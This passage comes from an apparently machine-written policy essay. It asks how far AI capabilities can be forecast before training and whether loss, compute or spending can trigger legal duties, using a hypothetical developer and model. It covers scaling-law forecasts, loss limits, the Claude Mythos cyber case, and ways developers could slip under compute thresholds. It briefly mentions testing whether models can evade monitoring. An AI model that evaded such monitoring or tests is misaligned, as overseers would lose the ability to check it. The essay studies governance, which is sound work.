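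The arithmetic also leaves out several things. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a single step that no small model can do makes the trend on the others nearly useless for forecasting. Agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, may notice a mistake and repair it. Attackers can often try again too, and a model with a success rate of 0.11 will succeed at least once in twenty independent attempts about 90% of the time. A law that refers to the ability to complete an attack would have to specify how many attempts count, and Larkfield would need to know that number to make a meaningful forecast.

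### Forecasts of particular skills

The GPT-4 report describes an early attempt to forecast a skill in roughly this way. OpenAI measured how often smaller models solved problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Taking logarithms makes a rise from 0.1% to 1% count as much as one from 10% to 100%, so very weak models still provide information. The forecast was accurate for the group of problems shown in the report and almost as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and for dangerous capabilities the hardest problems are often the ones a forecaster most wants to know about.

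Later studies give a better idea of typical errors. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first released in December 2024, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues forecast the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using small trial models that took only 1% as much compute as the targets. Every forecast was within two percentage points of the actual score on four multiple-choice tests, but the average error on four others was 6.9 points. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different data, could change the whole pattern.

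Schaeffer returned to the question in 2025 with a larger group. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examines five families of models on twelve standard multiple-choice benchmarks. It finds that scores are hard to predict partly because a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 5% to 20%, and that of a wrong option from 4% to 25%. The model assigns much more probability to the correct answer than before, but it now gets the question wrong because the wrong option has become more probable.

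These studies mostly concern raw or lightly trained models answering short questions. Forecasts for agents also have to account for post-training and the software around the model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict a general rating for each model, then used that rating to predict test scores. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would fix 87% of the real software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models then, had scored about 81%. An error of six points over nearly a year is quite good. But the forecast was for the best agent in the world by a certain date, and Larkfield needs one for Heron, which may be ahead of or behind the field.

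Trends over time can also change speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's older estimate was that this length doubled every seven months, but its estimate for models released in 2024 and 2025 is about three and a half months. Over 14 months, the older estimate implies a fourfold increase and the newer one a sixteenfold increase. METR had noticed signs of the change in its original report but had only six data points.

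Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this kind of forecast more systematically. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, hid the later data and checked how well each curve predicted it. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. The best fit gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a separate trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several other curves did almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. A developer could therefore get quite different forecasts for two coding skills, depending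 on which one post-training improved.

### What the loss figures of late 2026 add

If loss is easy to forecast and skills are hard, a developer might hope to predict a model's skills from its forecast loss. OpenAI's figures from November 2026 are the best public test of this idea.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that improvement through ever larger pretraining "may be hitting a wall". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since published losses that contradict this. They cover OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards and show a steep improvement in recent models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave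 the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively (strictly, these are geometric means). A reader could not infer from the difference between 40% and 47% that it separates GPT-4 from a model that does original mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's measurements of 13 models' loss on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

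The change of pace is consistent with scaling laws, which predict loss from compute for a particular training recipe, not from the date. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the pace changed because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, OpenAI's engineers could probably predict each new model's loss from their own small runs, while a regulator or other outsider extending the public trend would have been badly wrong. Part of the change might also be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord and considers it possible but unlikely, although OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

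Knowing the loss still doesn't tell a developer what the model can do. The same article points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Most of OpenAI's progress in between therefore came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar point with numbers in his reply to Pachocki. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

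| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses are nearly identical, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

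Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capabilities but not an upper one. For Larkfield, a very low forecast loss could therefore be good evidence that Heron will have a capability that earlier models had at a higher loss, at least if it receives similar post-training. But a high forecast loss is poor evidence that Heron will lack that capability, because good post-training may make up the difference. A developer who wants to show that a rule doesn't apply to its model needs an upper bound on the model's capabilities, so a loss forecast isn't enough.

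Forecasters can partly correct for post-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters from the loss of the underlying base model and the release date. Together these explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best such models improved overall. This is encouraging for forecasting general ability, though explaining known scores is easier than predicting new ones. It is also weak evidence about hacking in particular, since two models with the same overall score can have quite different strengths.

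The relationship between loss and capability may also be changing. In December 2026 METR investigated why loss had begun to fall much faster while two broad capability indices kept to their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Loss measures one token at a time, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. Whatever the explanation, a forecaster who had assumed that capability scores would speed up along with the loss would have been wrong.

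### Loss as a limit

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also suggests that companies use loss to inform shared safety standards. Developers would promise not to cross "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would agree beforehand on a concrete milestone for this, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

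A loss limit is attractive under the notice premise because it allows a developer to slow down without forecasting capabilities. Larkfield can forecast Heron's loss before training, watch it fall during the run and stop before the limit, without knowing what Heron could do at that point. Pachocki writes of the capabilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in a comment reproduced by Don't Worry About the Vase, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

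Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He welcomes shared measures for pacing AI development but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted the more capable o3. Developers can also change the measured loss through training methods or the test format, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply. And a limit might encourage developers to pretrain smaller models and rely on heavier reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

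Measurement looks like the most manageable problem. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token and makes a simple comparison between the companies misleading. A regulator could measure loss per character instead. Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but they might miss subtler changes or disagree about whether those changes counted as manipulation.

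Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit, as long as a reasonable third party oversees it. They think that an incomplete rule can still slow progress and that companies can amend it later. They worry more that, while the limit is in force, developers could keep discovering better training methods without using them. Those methods could leak, or allow a company that broke the agreement to catch up quickly. Ivanov's figures suggest that a cap on loss could at most halve the rate of progress, if the findings for open models also apply to the leading closed ones.

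Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. His objections to loss are strong if a limit has to keep dangerous models from being built. But most of his alternatives require a model to exist already, so they can't replace loss where it is most useful, in giving a developer a number to plan around before training. An expected loss below some level could be a sensible reason to prepare for dangerous capabilities, even if a loss above that level wouldn't justify taking fewer precautions.

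### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before others had a similar model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Its hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously.

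By that account, the skill was unintended in that Anthropic didn't train for it. It is less clear whether it was also unpredicted, because models were already visibly getting better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tracked these skills since 2023. Within two years, the best models had gone from barely managing beginners' tasks to carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable test networks. AISI called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

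Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities. It combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and fits a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Extending the trend would have predicted a model as good at exploits as Mythos Preview, but not until about November 2026.

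Epoch AI considers it unclear how much better Mythos Preview is than older models at *finding* flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. In curl, a heavily checked networking program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other users reported few false alarms, perhaps because the model can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

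The seven-month figure also benefits from hindsight. Older benchmarks had become too easy to show the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and much of the measured gap comes from newer ones, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which researchers released later. A forecaster working before the model was trained could not have drawn quite the same trend line. Even a good trend may be little help in predicting the next model. AISI found that dropping any single model from its data on earlier systems left the estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and reasonably took this as a sign that no single model was driving the trend. But over a year, a doubling time of 4.1 months implies tasks 7.6 times as long, while 5.0 months implies tasks 5.3 times as long, and neither estimate allows for a model that departs from the trend.

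An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but the version that Anthropic shared in April was much stronger. This smaller detail of the case may matter more to Larkfield, because if hacking ability can change that much between two versions of one model, a forecast made before the first version existed must have a wide margin of error.

A developer can forecast a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about its consequences. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, gives even odds that people had exaggerated the model's abilities, but notes that a straight line on a graph is compatible with a huge jump in practical effect. In the ten-step attack, for example, raising the success rate of each step from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the chance that all ten succeed from about 11% to 60%. A developer therefore needs to predict the score and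 know at what score the model becomes dangerous.

### Which forecasts are good enough for a legal duty

A rough forecast is enough to support a duty to plan ahead. A real possibility that Heron will be good at hacking justifies requiring Larkfield to schedule hacking tests and decide who can halt the training run. General trends and the performance of existing models are enough to establish that possibility. If Heron turns out not to be good at hacking, Larkfield will have wasted some staff time.

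Decisions about expensive precautions need something closer to a probability. The earlier forecast was that Heron will succeed at 0.92 of the steps in an attack, with a margin of 0.03. If that margin is an 80% confidence interval with normally distributed errors, the chance that Heron will complete the attack at least half the time is about 29%. That is above the 20% at which building the hardened facility made financial sense, so building it makes sense despite the forecast's imprecision. With inspectors who catch only half of all breaches, the threshold was 40%, and the same forecast would not justify building. A forecast can therefore be useful without establishing whether Heron will succeed that often, but Larkfield has to be able to trust the 29%. Few forecasters of dangerous capabilities have made enough predictions for anyone to check how reliable their probabilities are.

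A forecast is a poor basis for punishing Larkfield if Heron turns out to have a capability it was expected to lack. When the forecast chance of a capability is 29%, a developer that expects it to be absent will be wrong in more than a quarter of such cases, however careful it is. A forecast is also a poor reason to excuse Heron from later tests, because post-training can add capabilities that no forecast of the loss would reveal, and forecasts of particular skills are least accurate where the small models fail completely. Larkfield might reasonably use a favourable forecast to decide which tests to run first, but not to skip any.

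The premise that a model's capabilities are unknown before training is weakest for capabilities that other models already have. If several existing frontier models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Larkfield plans to train Heron with more compute and a similar emphasis on code, it should expect Heron to be able to do the same. It could still be wrong, for example if it removes security material from the data or if the project fails, but it could hardly say that it had no way of knowing. The developer of the first model with a capability, however, has no earlier model to compare with and may not know which test to run.

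## Training compute as a trigger that can be known in advance

Larkfield can't know before training what Heron will be able to do, but it does know how large a training run it is planning. The commonest answer to the argument is therefore to make training compute the trigger instead of a capability. For a language model, a standard approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The computer uses two operations to multiply the parameter by a number and add the product to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For Heron, this gives 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

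Larkfield's planned training compute is 20% above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and about an eighth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. Larkfield can make both comparisons before it reserves any chips.

A rule still has to define which parameters count. For the K2 Team's largest model, N could be all 375 billion parameters or only the roughly 23 billion used for any one token. For the main run of 15.1 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the smaller number, well below the European threshold, and 3.4 × 10²⁵ with the larger, well above it. The lower figure is correct because parameters that aren't used for a token require no computation.

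### Checking the figure and dodging it

Outsiders can also estimate compute from hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its full rated speed. If Larkfield's chips averaged 40% of that speed, training Heron in 90 days would take about 12,000 of them. A company that rented Larkfield the chips could work out, without seeing Heron's design or data, that the run used at most 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP even at full speed, which is below 10²⁶. To check a claim about Heron's hacking skill, a regulator would need access to the model and people able to test it.

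Compute is also a rough guide to what a developer can afford. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the final training run at about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, using an optimistic 2024 rental price and leaving out staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore spares most startups and universities. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues make a similar case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They also suggest that, even where no statute sets a threshold, a court hearing a negligence claim could treat high training compute as a sign that the harm was foreseeable.

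Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold is hard to evade without sacrificing performance. With a given design and training method, less compute generally means a weaker model, whereas a developer may be able to lower a benchmark score on purpose and keep the underlying skill. But the size of the sacrifice depends on how far above the threshold a developer is. Larkfield could get Heron just under 10²⁵ FLOP by training on 8.3 trillion tokens instead of ten trillion. By DeepMind's formula, its loss would rise from about 1.843 to 1.848, and customers would probably never notice. A developer planning ten times as much compute as Larkfield would have to cut more than nine tenths of it to get under the threshold, and its model would be clearly worse.

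Developers who can easily evade the compute threshold do limited damage if their only method is to train slightly less. A version of Heron trained just under the threshold is almost as dangerous as the original, or almost as harmless, and a slightly different threshold would have treated the two alike. Methods that keep the capability but move the compute somewhere else are a bigger problem.

### Selecting models for scrutiny

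Heim and Koessler argue that a crude proxy for risk, such as training compute, should trigger only light, provisional duties, while a better proxy can justify more burdensome and lasting ones. Like Schuett and colleagues, they would use compute to select models for notification, testing and risk assessment, and then base the final safeguards on the results. They also think most AI rules should ignore compute, since a small model can infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants just as a large one can.

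Other regulators also use a simple threshold to decide when a closer assessment is needed. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks, it first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level, and does a more thorough assessment only if it does. The EU requires online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

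A hypothetical example shows why the cost of a duty matters when setting its threshold. Suppose that companies plan 100 large training runs in a year and that five will produce a dangerous model, although nobody knows which. A high threshold covers 20 runs, including four of the dangerous ones. A lower threshold covers 60 runs, including all five. The lower threshold therefore adds 40 runs to catch one more dangerous model. If the duty is testing that costs $1 million per run, catching that model costs an extra $40 million, which may be worthwhile. If the duty is to build the $30 million hardened facility for each run, the extra cost is $1.2 billion. A lawmaker could sensibly set a low threshold for testing and a higher one for the facility, and Heim and Koessler likewise recommend higher thresholds for stricter requirements.

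### Precautions that a developer can drop

Some safeguards must be in place before a model is tested. If thieves copy Heron's parameters in the second month of training, a test in the fourth month comes too late to protect the parameters. Heim and Koessler accept that compute alone may trigger a few such precautions, for instance strong security during a large run, provided that the developer may remove any that later prove unnecessary. They thought, for example, that companies under the executive order should be allowed to relax their security after establishing that a model stayed below a set level of capability. They read the AI Act as taking a similar approach, because it lets a developer whose model is above the threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm).

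This condition makes a compute trigger much easier to defend. Larkfield doesn't have to accept that Heron is dangerous, only that a model of its size might be and that nobody can check yet. The duty is based on training compute, which Larkfield knows, and lasts only until Heron's capabilities are known.

The condition's value to Larkfield depends on how much of a precaution's cost Larkfield can recover. If construction accounts for $24 million of the facility's $30 million cost, a reassuring test after training saves at most the other $6 million. By contrast, Larkfield can lift a restriction on which employees may use Heron in an afternoon. Being able to remove precautions therefore helps more with those whose cost builds up over time than with those that Larkfield must finish before the run begins.

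Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as showing that a precaution is unnecessary. Heim and Koessler point out that it is hard to prove a model lacks a capability, and that small changes in the wording of a test can change the result. If the law requires certainty, developers will never be able to drop a precaution. But Larkfield has a reason to make feeble attempts at hacking if any failed attempt is enough. A workable rule would probably specify the tests and how much effort to put into them, and reinstate the precaution if later training made Heron substantially more capable.

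### From compute to danger

Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations. More compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean greater risk. None of these links is tight. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors at each link were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

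A model's capabilities don't fully determine how much harm it does. A model that finds software flaws may help defenders more than attackers, and the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how quickly hospitals and banks install updates. Neither training compute nor a capability test measures these things, so some of the imprecision would remain even if Larkfield knew exactly what Heron could do.

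The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that compute was a doubtful measure of risk and that fixed thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude proxy, but reply that Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. Existing rules mostly use compute to decide which developers must notify, test and report, and a crude proxy can be good enough for that.

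This answers the complaint about imprecision better than the complaint about obsolescence, because even a filter meant only to select models for scrutiny fails if it stops catching dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and they thought post-training was unlikely to let a model match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute, so regulators would have time to adjust. Evidence since then has supported Hooker's view more than theirs.

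### The same capability for less compute

The compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling as researchers find better designs and training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of about six each year. The estimate comes from a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale, so that researchers can compare two models even if they haven't been given the same tests.

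At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today takes 10²⁶ / 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two years later. Chips also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. Starting from their figure of $70 million, the two trends together give:

| Years later | Compute for the same capability | Cost of that compute |
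|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $70 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $8.4 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | $120,000 |

After about 15 months, a developer could train a model with this capability using less than the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate depends on the assumption that the average gain applies to this capability. The compute needed for hacking might fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for general skill, and a method that helps a large model may do little for a small one.

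Lowering the threshold by a factor of six every year would keep the rule aimed at the same capability, but by the third year it would apply to projects that a university department could afford, and would no longer fall mainly on rich companies. Heim and Koessler note that efficiency gains make smaller runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but also bring in more developers with fewer resources, which is a reason to raise it. They add that a given capability may become less dangerous as defences improve, so the threshold need not fall as fast as efficiency rises.

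Even a fixed threshold may come to cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models such thresholds will capture by the end of 2028, with one estimate ranging from 103 to 306. A regulator could be reading hundreds of notifications while a newer, more efficient model that deserved its attention stayed below the threshold.

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold no longer covers every developer who can reproduce last year's capabilities, which limits its use to a lawmaker worried about a particular capability. It remains more useful to one worried about new capabilities. The richest developers also benefit from efficiency gains and can combine the new methods with the largest training runs, so a threshold near the top of the range can still identify the developers most likely to produce a new capability. This is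 an advantage because new capabilities are the hardest to forecast in other ways.

### Compute outside the count

A 2025 article by Epoch AI and contributors to Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter examined other ways compute thresholds go wrong. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, so it mattered little how a rule treated the rest. Reasoning training changed that. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and o1 scored 77% at its high setting. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's pretraining. Part of the gain came from o1's longer reasoning before each answer. Epoch AI estimates that spending the reasoning training compute on more pretraining instead would have barely changed the score.

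One operation of reasoning training can thus add far more capability than one operation of pretraining, but a threshold that adds up operations treats them as equal. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training used little compute and partly because developers repeat it often. That was reasonable in 2024 but has become much less so. Epoch AI estimates that developers were soon increasing the compute they used for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months.

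The AI Act's preamble instead counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by other models). This makes the count more complete but harder to know in advance. Suppose Larkfield trains Heron on only 8 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Heron would end up just below the 10²⁵ threshold if post-training adds 3%, and above it if post-training adds 10%. Larkfield will keep post-training Heron until it is satisfied with the test results, so it may not know whether Heron will cross the threshold until months into the project. As post-training grows, developers become less able to predict total compute from their plans.

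Larkfield could also use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. If Larkfield spent 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a teacher and 5 × 10²⁴ on a student, the student would fall below both well-known thresholds under a rule that counted only its own training.

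A lawmaker can respond by adding the teacher's compute to the student's. This works well when one company trains both models, because it has both figures, but less well when the teacher belongs to another company. Microsoft's phi-4, for example, learned partly from text written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer in that position may not know how much compute its supplier used, and so may not know in advance whether the law covers its own model. The law could solve this by requiring suppliers to disclose the figure, or at least whether it exceeds the threshold.

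Fine-tuning someone else's model raises a similar difficulty. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute, typically 1% of the amount used in pretraining, which would be 10²⁴ FLOP for a model at the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶. A fine-tuning threshold this high protects small companies that adapt existing models, but it also exempts fine-tuning that uses little compute and makes a model much better at one dangerous task.

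Finally, some compute goes into using the model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that allowing agents more computation during a test changes which tasks they can solve and how fast the best models appear to improve. AISI had earlier found that tests with modest limits on computation understate what models can do in cyberattacks. Larkfield can't add this compute to its total before training, because the amount depends on how much customers later spend. Tools can also change what a model can do. Heim and Koessler suggest leaving a margin for future improvements of this sort, for instance by setting the threshold about ten times lower. The lower threshold would cover more of the models that later become dangerous, but also many more that don't.

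### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. He attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

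The next day, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Kaplan says the models in many cases used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, and that a clarification on Twitter confirmed the figure includes post-training. Leaving out reinforcement learning therefore does not explain the low number.

The White House chose the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in October 2023 to catch future models more powerful than any that then existed. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler still knew of no model officially reported to have reached it. Sixfold yearly gains in training efficiency multiply to 216 over three years, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 would be comparable to one trained with about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP using 2023 methods. If that is even roughly right, some of the Claude models below the threshold are well beyond anything the White House could have had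 in mind when it chose the number.

A threshold of 10²⁶ would thus have missed most of one leading developer's new models in 2026, though it might have caught the strongest. In a reply to backslashN, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan's wording is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. In that case, the threshold would have alerted a regulator to Anthropic but given it little information about most of the models Anthropic sold. A threshold of 10²⁵ has probably worked better, but Kaplan gives no figures for individual models, and "considerably less" could mean that some were below that too.

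Public estimates of training compute may be too inaccurate to verify which models cross the line. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now thinks that several of them used less than 10²⁶. A careful outsider was thus probably wrong by a factor of three or more, enough to put those models on the wrong side of the line. Records from a chip supplier would be much better evidence, but if a developer owns its data centres or trains several models on the same chips, the total wouldn't be enough to work out how much compute went into each model.

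backslashN worries most about international agreements that would slow AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips. If a frontier model takes less compute than people thought, a government or company could more easily train one in secret. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Both numbers are guesses, but his point is sound. What matters for a threshold is the smallest run that can produce the dangerous capability, and an average over all of a company's models doesn't reveal that.

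### Early knowledge or a closer fit

Correcting compute for better algorithms makes it track danger more closely. The corrected figure, called effective compute, is the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. If Larkfield's methods are 36 times as efficient as those of two years ago, Heron's 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP count as 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute. But Larkfield can measure that factor only by testing the finished model. Before training, it would have to extrapolate from small models, which is uncertain. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators against using effective compute for now, although they think companies can use it internally, for example to decide when to test a model.

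A threshold could also be set at one tenth of the compute used in the world's largest training run, so that no regulator would have to choose a new number each year. Larkfield might not know the size of that run, however, since its competitors keep such figures secret, and Kaplan's disclosure shows how wrong public guesses can be. A regulator with access to the figures could publish the threshold every January and promise not to change it for runs already under way. But the threshold would rise with the leading developer's compute even if smaller models were still dangerous. If one company trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, the rule would stop covering models below 10²⁷ FLOP, including those it had covered the day before.

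Both adjustments show that a closer fit usually means developers know less in advance. A regulator can limit that loss by doing the difficult estimating itself and giving developers a simple number. It could review the latest tests twice a year, judge how small a run could produce a dangerous model with current methods, and set the threshold somewhat below that. Larkfield would have a number to plan around, and the regulator, which can see results from many companies, would keep it up to date. The consequences of a mistake would still depend on what the number triggered. If it triggers tests, a threshold that is too low makes Larkfield spend money on tests it didn't need, and one that is too high leaves a dangerous model untested, unless some other fact about the model or its developer also triggers scrutiny.

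For this reason, being below a compute threshold should never count as evidence that a model is safe. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced capabilities to appear among the developers that spend the most on compute, which is a good reason to look there first. But that doesn't justify letting Larkfield skip its hacking tests because Heron used 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

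## Triggers based on the developer, on expected capability and on novelty

Before it trains Heron, Larkfield knows how much it spends on research as well as how much compute it plans to use. It also has some idea of how capable Heron will be, and it can compare its plans with existing models. A lawmaker could attach a duty to any of these facts.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, propose that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers, whichever models they are training. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Larkfield can find the first figure in its accounts and the second in its budget, so it normally knows in January whether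 the law covers it, even if it hasn't yet chosen Heron's size. Because the clause includes planned spending, it covers a start-up that has just raised $3 billion as soon as the start-up plans to spend the money, even though it has hardly any past spending. A small gap remains for a company that budgets $900 million and overspends, since the clause would cover it only once it revised its plan, and by then it might have finished training.

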